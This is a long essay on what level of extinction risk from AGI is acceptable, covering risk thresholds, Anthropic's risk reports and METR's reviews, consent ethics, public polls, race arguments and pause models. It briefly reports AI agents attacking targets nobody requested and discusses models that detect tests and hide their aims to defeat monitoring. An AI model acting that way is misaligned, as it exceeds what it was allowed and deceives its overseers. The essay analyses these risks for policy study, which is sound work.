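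Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who work on AI governance, compared two kinds of rule in 2024. A risk threshold is a direct limit on the probability of a given harm. A capability threshold is an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt if a model has it. They think risk thresholds are better in principle, because harm is what we care about, but much harder to apply. They advise choosing risk thresholds first, using them to set the capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds day to day. They don't propose a figure for extinction, and they think regulators are the most legitimate people to set one.

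### What the EU Code and the companies require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to an official rule. Signatories that develop the most capable models must assess several large-scale risks, including loss of control. They must decide in advance what would make each risk acceptable by defining measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. They must leave a safety margin and may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take further measures, which can mean restricting or withdrawing the model.

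That is a real obligation, but the developer chooses the tiers. The Code lets signatories express risk estimates in numbers or words, and it sets no maximum probability for extinction or any other outcome.

The companies' own frameworks don't set one either. OpenAI and Google DeepMind define levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level calls for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays Nathan Calvin's charge that the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when the science is changing every month, but a limit does little to constrain a company that can loosen it when close to reaching it.

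Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes risks in words rather than probabilities. It rates severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment as "very unlikely", based on four arguments that each make it "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one, as they did for the risk of black holes at CERN, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. A model that could detect when it was being tested and hide its aims might defeat several of Anthropic's arguments at once. Anthropic lists models' ability to detect tests among the limitations of its case.

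### Could a developer show that it meets a limit?

Anthropic's report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the previous report had called the risk "very low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, then examined Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.

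The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it.

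This matters for AGI because an argument that a model is too weak to do harm fails once the model is strong enough to do harm. AGI's developers would need to show that it was safe for some other reason, and the reviewers found the other reasons inadequate.

METR's reviews of a different danger, that AI might automate research and speed up its own progress, follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found that the company's evidence did not establish this. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a small staff survey as a "no". Part of what persuaded METR was evidence from after the model's release, including the lack of any public report that it had automated a key field. Such evidence would come too late for a danger that could end in extinction. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated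 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still found that the risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the whole field is at this stage. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and that it is hard to confidently bound the risk even for the next few months. She finds the companies' claims too vague to verify or refute.

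Suppose a developer argues that its AGI is safe, and the chance of extinction if the argument is wrong is 5%. By the formula from Ord and colleagues, keeping the risk within 0.001% requires the chance that the argument is wrong to be below 0.00001/0.05, or one in 5,000. That is lower than the error rate they estimate for published medical papers, and outside reviewers have just called the leading example of such an argument inadequate. To meet Russell's figure for a single year, the chance of a mistake would have to be below one in five million. So nobody can now show that an AGI would meet any limit in the table.

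### Is a number any use if nobody can measure the risk?

Many people conclude, with some reason, that numerical limits for AGI are pointless. A false number can be worse than none because people can mistake it for knowledge. Buck told readers in 1959 that physicists had calculated the odds of vaporising the Earth, but the physicists had made no such calculation. A company that had to show a risk below one in 100,000 could probably find assumptions that produced that figure. Capability thresholds are harder to fudge because other people can test whether a model has the capability.

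A low limit also doesn't account for what people would lose without AGI. Risks thousands of times higher could be acceptable in the economists' models because those models include that loss. A limit that nobody can show they meet is a ban in practice. There may be good reasons for a ban, but its supporters ought to argue for it openly rather than impose it by setting a very low limit.

On the other side, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned NASA not to launch. Those engineers, like people estimating the risk from AI, had no large statistical trials to rely on. Risk managers often have to work with rough and disputed expert judgements, and they can't wait for better figures when doing nothing is one of the choices. The paper adds that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny.

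That last point seems to me the strongest argument for having a limit. Rough estimates can't distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in ten million, so they can't show that an AGI is safe. But the estimates for AGI are thousands of times higher than the loosest limit in the table, so AGI would exceed that limit even if they were 100 times too high. A developer who wanted to go ahead would then have to explain why the estimates are wrong by more than that, or why the benefits justify a much higher limit, instead of just calling the risk "low".

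Physicists who wanted to run the collider had ended up judging for themselves how much risk was acceptable. Kent therefore wanted the limit agreed before anyone planned a risky experiment, and he wanted the debate to include experts with no stake in the outcome. AI companies are now in the same position as those physicists. The figures in the table don't solve this problem, because each came from a handful of scientists and no public body has adopted any of them for AI.

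## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf?

A heart patient can accept the risk of a dangerous operation for himself alone, but a developer who launches AGI puts eight billion people at risk. Most of them have had no chance to agree or refuse. Imposing a risk on people without asking them isn't always wrong; drivers, for example, do it to pedestrians. Philosophers have tried to explain why such ordinary risks are permissible, but most of their explanations are hard to extend to AGI.

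### A right against risk

On the simplest account, each person has a right that others not harm her or put her at risk of harm. This right would forbid a developer to launch an AGI that has any chance of killing people who haven't agreed to it. But almost anything a person does has some tiny chance of hurting a stranger, so a right against every risk would also forbid driving, flying and lighting a fire. Robert Nozick discussed this difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

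One solution is to limit the right to risks above a certain size. The threshold is hard to set, but at the probabilities researchers give, AGI is not a borderline case. The World Health Organization counts about 1.19 million road deaths a year, or one person in 6,700. A 5% chance of extinction exposes each person to as much risk of death as more than 300 years of traffic at that rate, so a threshold could easily allow driving and forbid building AGI.

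Nozick also considered letting people impose risks if they compensate anyone they harm. Compensation works for a damaged fence but much less well for a death. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

### A fair exchange of risks

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the same right but allows exceptions. In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), he proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits her. Driving can meet this condition. Drivers endanger one another about equally and all get where they want to go, and people who never drive still depend on ambulances and deliveries. Each person exposed has to benefit on balance, so it isn't enough for the total benefits to exceed the total harms.

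Building AGI is hard to justify under either half of Hansson's condition. The exchange of risks is one-sided, since a few companies endanger everyone else and hardly anyone could endanger them in return. Whether each person gains depends on who gets the treatments. If only a rich minority got them, the condition would fail, however many years the launch added to the average life.

People can also correct a system of many small risks. A country that finds its roads kill too many people can lower the speed limit. Over a lifetime of journeys, the gains and dangers roughly even out. An AGI launch that could kill everyone is one large risk, and if it goes badly, nobody can change the rules afterwards.

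### Prospects beforehand or losses afterwards

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this view, we weigh the strength of each person's objection separately, so small gains to millions of people can't add up to outweigh one person's death.

Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. Some judge a risk by each person's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out (the *ex ante* view), while others judge it by the losses of the people who end up harmed (the *ex post* view).

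Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view, gives an example in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015). A virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed limb. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. The second vaccine offers every child better prospects, so the ex ante view favours it. But about 1,000 children will die if doctors use it, and each loses far more than the use of a limb, so the ex post view favours the first vaccine. Critics of the ex post view also object that it would forbid much of ordinary life, because any large building programme will kill somebody.

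Applying the ex ante view to AGI means looking at whoever has the worst prospects rather than at the average. Suppose a successful launch would give everyone a very long life. Young people would still want a later launch than the average person would, as in Bostrom's example, but even they would prefer an early launch to none, so their complaint is only about the date. Someone who would never get the life-extending treatments has a much stronger complaint, because she faces the same chance of death without gaining any years.

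The ex post view gives an odd result. Compare an AGI that has a 5% chance of killing everyone with an industry that exposes each person on Earth to a separate one-in-a-million chance of death. The industry will almost certainly kill about 8,000 people, so someone will almost certainly have the strongest possible objection. With the AGI, there is a 95% chance that nobody dies. If we discount an objection by the chance that anyone will be in a position to make it, the objection to AGI is only a twentieth as strong, even though AGI causes 50,000 times as many expected deaths. If we don't discount, we have to forbid the particle collider as well. The ex ante view does better because it is based on each person's risk, which is 50,000 times larger with AGI.

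Each person faces the same risk whether a 5% chance of death comes from a shared catastrophe or from eight billion separate lotteries. The lotteries would kill about 400 million people, which would be horrific, but the survivors could look after the orphans and ban the technology. The shared catastrophe has a 95% chance of killing no one and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Anyone who wants humanity to outlive them has a reason to fear it more, and a comparison of individual survival odds leaves that reason out.

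### A claim to a share of the benefits

If nobody can pay the victims afterwards, perhaps developers should compensate people for the risk itself, as Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence whether or not she agreed to it, so they think fairness requires that she get a commensurate share of the benefits if all goes well.

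They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people on whom others impose risks, especially where full payment after the harm is impossible because the victim would be dead. In a footnote they warn against applying the principle too eagerly, because an inventor who has to pay for the risks he creates, but gets nothing for the good he does strangers, may give up useful experiments.

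Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, just 5% of output would give everyone $40,000 a year. With that much wealth, they argue, the important thing is that others get some share of it.

It is less clear whether $40,000 a year would be adequate compensation for the risk. If a life is worth $10 million, as American agencies assume, fair compensation for a 5% chance of death is $500,000, or about thirteen years of that income, given that only survivors collect. But the $10 million figure comes from a rich country. Poor people accept less money for the same danger because they need it more, so if each person were paid what she would accept, the girl in Azerbaijan might get the least, a problem that equal shares would avoid.

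The promise to share would also have to bind whoever ends up in control. Bostrom and colleagues note that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without public support. People who controlled a successful superintelligence might be able to break any earlier promise, so a company's good intentions are not much of a guarantee.

Making people a generous and binding offer is not the same as getting their consent. The principle covers what people should receive, but not whether they may refuse. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs him, even if the patient ends up healthier and richer.

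### What people say when asked

Pollsters have rarely asked the most useful question, which is how large a chance of extinction people would accept in return for what AGI might bring, so Häggström's guess that most would refuse even 1% remains untested. Pollsters have mostly asked how worried people are and what they want companies and governments to do.

Several American polls from 2026 come fairly close. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. Public First polled people online for Politico on 13–15 September, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik gives the figures in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults, on 30 September. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*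 (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette at the end of September. The table paraphrases the questions.

| Question | Answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely | Jain |
| How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 46% large or moderate, 15% small, 7% none | Sputnik |
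| Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so concerned or not at all | Quinnipiac |
| Should companies build AI smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% opposed | Mousicos |
| Should work on more advanced AI pause or go on? | 48% pause, 31% go on | Sputnik |
| Would you let the US fall behind other countries to make AI safer? | 43% would, 37% would take the risk in order to lead | Sputnik |
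| What should American AI companies do? | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down | Quinnipiac |
| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows them down? | 86% yes, 9% no | Quinnipiac |

Most American voters do not want companies to build superintelligence, but far fewer want AI development to stop. CBS News reached the same conclusion in September in *Will AI harm humans?* Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

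The question about falling behind comes closest to measuring what risk people would take, and respondents split almost evenly on it. But in that question, the downside of safety is losing a race. Respondents might answer differently if the downside were a delayed cure for cancer.

The wording of a poll question can greatly change the result. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), 68% supported a bill for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, twenty points more than favoured a pause in Politico's poll the same month. The effect was smaller in April 2023, when the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour of a pause after also telling people that some technology leaders disagreed, compared with 58% to 61% in YouGov's polls. That June, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The median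 answer was 15%, but the most common was about 1%.

Many of these opinions also seem shallow. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's survey named AI as one of their two top issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high. People who really expected everyone they know to die soon would probably rank it higher, though some may have had a distant century in mind or felt they could do nothing about it. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that such questions might produce "pseudo-opinions", because most people had never thought about the subject.

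Opinion is also dividing along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it stayed at about 45%. Concern may also have been at a peak when the September polls were taken. Sputnik notes that Politico's poll came in the same week as a public argument over two Anthropic employees who had put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%.

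### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

One proposal is to require public support before anyone develops superintelligence. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, as another signatory. By June 2026 the institute counted about 134,000 signatures.

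Both conditions must hold, so the public could keep the prohibition in place even if every scientist were satisfied. That is a much stronger right than compensation. But the signatories don't say what probability of disaster would count as safe, how strong public support must be, or whether people in every country have a say.

Stuart Russell, who signed the proposal to prohibit superintelligence, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). This understates the proposal, because the prohibition would work as a ban until somebody could show that a superintelligence was safe.

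Critics of such a prohibition can use two arguments that transhumanists had already made. Goertzel held that researchers would learn how to make AGI safe by building early versions. If so, scientists can't reach a consensus before those versions are built. This objection has some force because, although the statement allows work on weaker systems, evidence from them may not apply to a superintelligence. Max More feared that only an authoritarian world regime could enforce a halt. The statement doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition, and people might stop supporting it once they saw what enforcement involved.

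The institute published a poll of Americans along with the statement. In the poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The 64% includes people who think nobody should ever develop it, according to *Polls and surveys*, a list by the campaign group PauseAI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded in the announcement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that doesn't follow. Someone can dislike unregulated development and still want the United States to develop superintelligence first, and others may have had no opinion. The 64% is enough to show that developing superintelligence lacked strong public support.

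PauseAI also lists British results from YouGov, in which 74% wanted the government to prevent the rapid creation of superhuman AI and over 60% supported a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide. But most of the polling covers Americans, who are about 4% of the people at risk.

### Would a need for consent stop everything?

Hardly anyone asks that a risky project have the agreement of everyone it exposes, which would let a single person block any dam, vaccine factory or airport. Even Häggström would settle for a solid majority, and legislatures often accept risks on behalf of minorities, as when they license nuclear reactors. The people near a reactor can vote the government out, take it to court or move away.

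Most of the people AGI would endanger have no vote in the places where its developers work. States have disputed this kind of risk before. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over nuclear tests that spread fallout across the Pacific. The court never decided whether France had the right to expose them to the fallout, because France announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere.

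No existing institution clearly has the authority to accept a risk of extinction for everyone. A vote in the UN General Assembly would come closest, although many member governments have never won a free election. It would still be better than a decision by a company's board, since the governments answer to at least some of the people at risk.

### The dying haven't agreed to wait

Nobody asks people who are dying now whether they want AGI delayed. If it's wrong to gamble with people's lives without their consent, it might seem just as wrong to withhold a cure without their consent.

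The usual answer is that failing to save someone is different from putting him in danger. Doctors sometimes give a dying patient an untested drug at his request, and they can do so because only he bears the risk. If the drug had a 5% chance of killing everyone in the hospital, his request would not be enough to justify giving it to him.

That answer is weaker if a government bans AGI, because it is then stopping people from building something that might have saved him, and he has a real complaint. But the ban leaves him with an illness he already had, while a launch exposes other people to a new danger that they may have refused. How much this difference matters depends on the chances of a cure and of extinction. If AGI were almost certain to cure him and the chance of extinction were one in a billion, it would be callous to let him die because some people had not agreed. If the chance of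 extinction is 5%, the people who refuse have the better case.

### Can people consent to something they misunderstand?

Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo in October 2025. In the same survey, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Public First found that only 23% of Americans thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, but that 44% had not known leading AI companies were trying to create one. According to *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, only about a quarter of an American sample named AI, unprompted, among the most likely causes of human extinction.

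Opinions this new can change quickly. Kestin and Soares found that a talk Soares gave at Harvard raised the audience's median estimate of the risk from 50% to 70%. A talk by a skeptic such as LeCun might have lowered it.

This is a good reason not to let a poll settle the question, but it doesn't entitle the developers to decide instead. They know more about their systems, but they also stand to gain from going ahead, and 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Leaving the decision to independent experts wouldn't settle it either, because the researchers in Field's survey disagreed about when anyone should build AGI. Experts also can't judge from their knowledge of machine learning how much a longer life is worth to a stranger.

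A better response to ignorance is to inform people before asking them. Ireland did this before its 2018 referendum on abortion, when 99 citizens chosen at random spent several weekends hearing experts and campaigners from both sides, then voted on recommendations. An assembly drawn from many countries could do the same with AGI. Its members could say what chance of extinction they would accept and for what benefits, a question pollsters have neglected.

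## Does it justify the risk that someone else would build AGI anyway?

A developer can admit that hardly anyone has agreed to the risk and still go ahead, arguing that if it stopped, a less careful company or a hostile state would build AGI instead, and the danger would be the same or worse. On this argument, the developer's choice affects only who builds AGI and how carefully, so it can justifiably take part in a project that it would forbid if it could decide for everyone.

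Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20% if a careful company stays out. If it enters, it has a one-in-three chance of building AGI first, and its own AGI would carry a 10% risk. The total risk is then

1/3 × 10% + 2/3 × 20% ≈ 16.7%.

Entering cuts the risk by more than three percentage points, which saves about 270 million lives in expectation. But that gain is easy to lose. If the extra competition makes the other companies hurry and raises their risk from 20% to 25%, the total risk returns to 20%. The gain also disappears if there was a one-in-six chance that the others would have stopped had this company stayed out, because the risk without it was then only 16.7%.

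The argument works only if others would continue anyway, the company is in fact safer than they are, and its entry doesn't speed up the race much. Even then, the argument shows only that a 16.7% risk is better than a 20% risk, not that 16.7% is acceptable. A company whose only reason for building AGI is that others would build it anyway should welcome a law that stops everyone, including itself.

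### How OpenAI and Anthropic have used it

In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk that became public through a lawsuit, Sam Altman said he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. But the company's 2018 charter promises that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would slow the race by helping that project instead of competing with it.

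Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the company calls its work a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Anthropic adds that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and with less commercial pressure.

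Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation might be 10% to 25%. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Both figures include outcomes short of extinction. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable".

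In his latest essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei argues that the probability of disaster from AI depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He still considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

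Only the first of these reasons depends on what others will do. The other two would apply even if nobody else were trying to build AGI, so Amodei's case doesn't rest on inevitability alone. But it relies heavily on his belief that safe AI is possible, and a 25% chance of things going very badly is a large risk to accept because of that belief.

### Would the others really continue?

There is good evidence that someone else would build AGI. In September 2025, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. American companies are also "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Amodei (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so if one dropped out, another would soon reach the same point.

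In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable for companies to build. He notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably when Amodei called in September for slower development. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had asked the American government in July to support an international effort to pace AI, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

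If each company continues only because it expects the others to, each may be right about the others, but they could all agree to stop. Critics of the employees' letter complained that the industry was asking Washington to halt work that the companies could halt themselves. That complaint is a little unfair to any single company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) points out that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. The US government could remove that obstacle for American companies, but it can't give orders to China.

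### Is the careful developer safer?

Amodei's evidence is mostly about Anthropic's influence on other companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top". This influence may well make the industry more careful, but it doesn't show that anyone is careful enough to build AGI.

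Amodei's September essay gives a reason for doubt. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and he wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. METR's reviewers also thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, a reason that would not apply to AGI.

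In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Olle Häggström had made a similar objection to the January essay, where Amodei wrote that people who don't build AI systems every day badly misjudge how often neat theoretical stories about AI turn out to be wrong. Häggström agrees that there are many complications, but says that if laboratory experience shows they will work out in humanity's favour, Amodei should give the public the detailed reasons.

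Häggström also suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does, and fears that such a person might launch superintelligence without everyone else's informed consent. A developer's motives don't show whether its systems are safe, but they are a reason not to let it judge whether it is being careful enough. Häggström's charge that Amodei wants to go "full speed ahead" fits the later essays less well, since they call for slowing down, but his request for detailed reasons still applies.

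### Does a careful developer speed up the race?

Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy overall, but nobody can check how the past six years would have gone without the company. He also says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

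People who worried about AI in someone else's hands have repeatedly responded by adding a competitor. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI as an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 as yet another alternative. Each of these companies can argue that someone less careful would build AGI anyway, although at most one of them can be the most careful.

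### When stopping is in a state's own interest

Governments make the same argument about one another, saying that if the United States paused, China would win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument using a game between two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard. Each chooses once, either to race to superintelligence or to pause and make it safe. The winner's system is safe if it paused, but if it raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which is ruinous for both states.

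Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. A catastrophe costs each state C. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C],

where s is 1 if the state pauses and 0.85 if it races, and s′ is the same for its rival. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but by less when there is more uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

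Suppose the states are equally advanced, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning and a payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82% and its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is how bad going from defeat to catastrophe is relative to going from victory to defeat. This payoff is below 0.5 when C is above about 1.6, so pausing is then the best response to a pause. If the rival races, a state that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning and is still exposed to the rival's mistakes, so pausing is worthwhile only if C is above 8.9.

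The table applies the paper's formulas to several cases. The last two keep the first row's assumptions but give one state a lead.

| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes everything | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| The same, with twice the uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| As in the first row, but the loser keeps 30% of the prize | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
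| Frontrunner with a 90% chance of winning if both race | always | C above 1.0 |
| Laggard with a 10% chance | C above 3.7 | C above 16.8 |

These thresholds produce four possible "worlds":

- In Preemption, C is low and both states race. This is what equal states in the first row do if C is below 1.6.
- In Trust, each state would pause if it expected the other to pause, and race if it expected the other to race. Equal states are in this position if C is between 1.6 and 8.9.
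- In Subversion, the Frontrunner pauses but the Laggard races. This happens in the unequal case if C is between 1.0 and 3.7.
- In Safe Harmony, C is high enough for both to pause.

The claim that the other side will race anyway is true in Preemption. In Trust it can be self-fulfilling, because both states race if both believe it. In Subversion it is true of the Laggard, but the Frontrunner still does better by pausing.

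C depends on how bad a government thinks defeat would be. A government that considers foreign domination as bad as extinction has a C of zero and will race against an equal. Arthur Compton's remark that Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind implies a very high C.

Roussel and colleagues chose 15% because a large share of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similar disaster, although the median estimate for extinction is around 5%. If racing carried a 5% risk, the 1.6 in the first row would rise to 2.9. The assumption that a pause removes the risk completely favours pausing more strongly.

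They also argue that governments increasingly recognise how harmful losing control would be, citing opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and President Biden's executive order on AI. This is weak evidence that a moratorium is near. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the declaration didn't stop anyone from racing to build AGI. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

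### Can a pause limit the risk without losing the lead?

A country that pauses alone can wait only until its rival catches up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) asks whether that is long enough to keep the risk under a limit. He takes many of his inputs from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The group suggests limiting each company to a 1% existential risk per month, and thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that halted.

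In Gan's scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, is 75% over that period. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If the company puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.

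The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can both keep the risk under the limit and preserve the company's lead.

Gan also describes a policy that could do both. The company first puts all its computing power into safety, then follows its original development path. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's delay, research that would have taken half of its computing power takes only an eighth. It can use the rest for safety. The policy works if safety research is about 21% more productive than the bare minimum. At that level, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

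That is a large reduction, but nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The limit is also very loose, because a risk of 1% a month adds up to 11% a year, more than a million times the yearly limit that Hendrycks and his colleagues proposed. If safety research is too unproductive, the leader has to exceed even this loose limit or let its rival catch up, and the argument from inevitability would be a reason to exceed it.

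### How long could a joint pause hold?

Rivals could avoid that choice by pausing together. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long such a pause could last. In his calculation, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. It takes that long because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances, and loses that source when the leader stops. Gan infers the 81% from his assumptions rather than measuring it, but it illustrates how a leader that pushes ahead can also speed up its rival.

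During a joint pause, each country needs enough time to detect cheating and respond. But computing power keeps growing, so a secret project could catch up faster as the pause goes on. In Gan's example, the time the trailing country would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. As this time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. Once it falls to 6.89 months, the cost of monitoring exceeds what one of the countries gains from the agreement.

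| Terms of the agreement | How long the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" has the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, nearly twice as long as the longest pause in the table. A treaty that also stopped the growth of computing power would remove the main reason the time to respond shrinks, though it would require more of both countries. Gan's figures for what each country gains and loses are assumptions, so the exact numbers of months mean little. But Gan seems right that an agreement that works when two governments sign it may fail two years later.

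Gan also finds that limiting only the leader can increase the danger to the world. In his example, a monthly risk limit lowers the leader's own risk but raises global risk, because it slows the leader late in development and lets the follower catch up when both have very capable systems.

### Bostrom's list of ways a pause can fail

In his paper on when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The table groups them under five headings, with answers a supporter of a ban might give.

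| Problem | Bostrom's examples | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad timing | The pause comes too early, and people refuse another; or nobody heeds the warnings, nothing happens, and the people who gave them lose credibility | A pause that comes too late may be useless |
| Work moves elsewhere | Development goes underground, to less scrupulous states or to the military; countries cheat on a treaty or accuse others of cheating | Inspect data centres and allow no military exemption |
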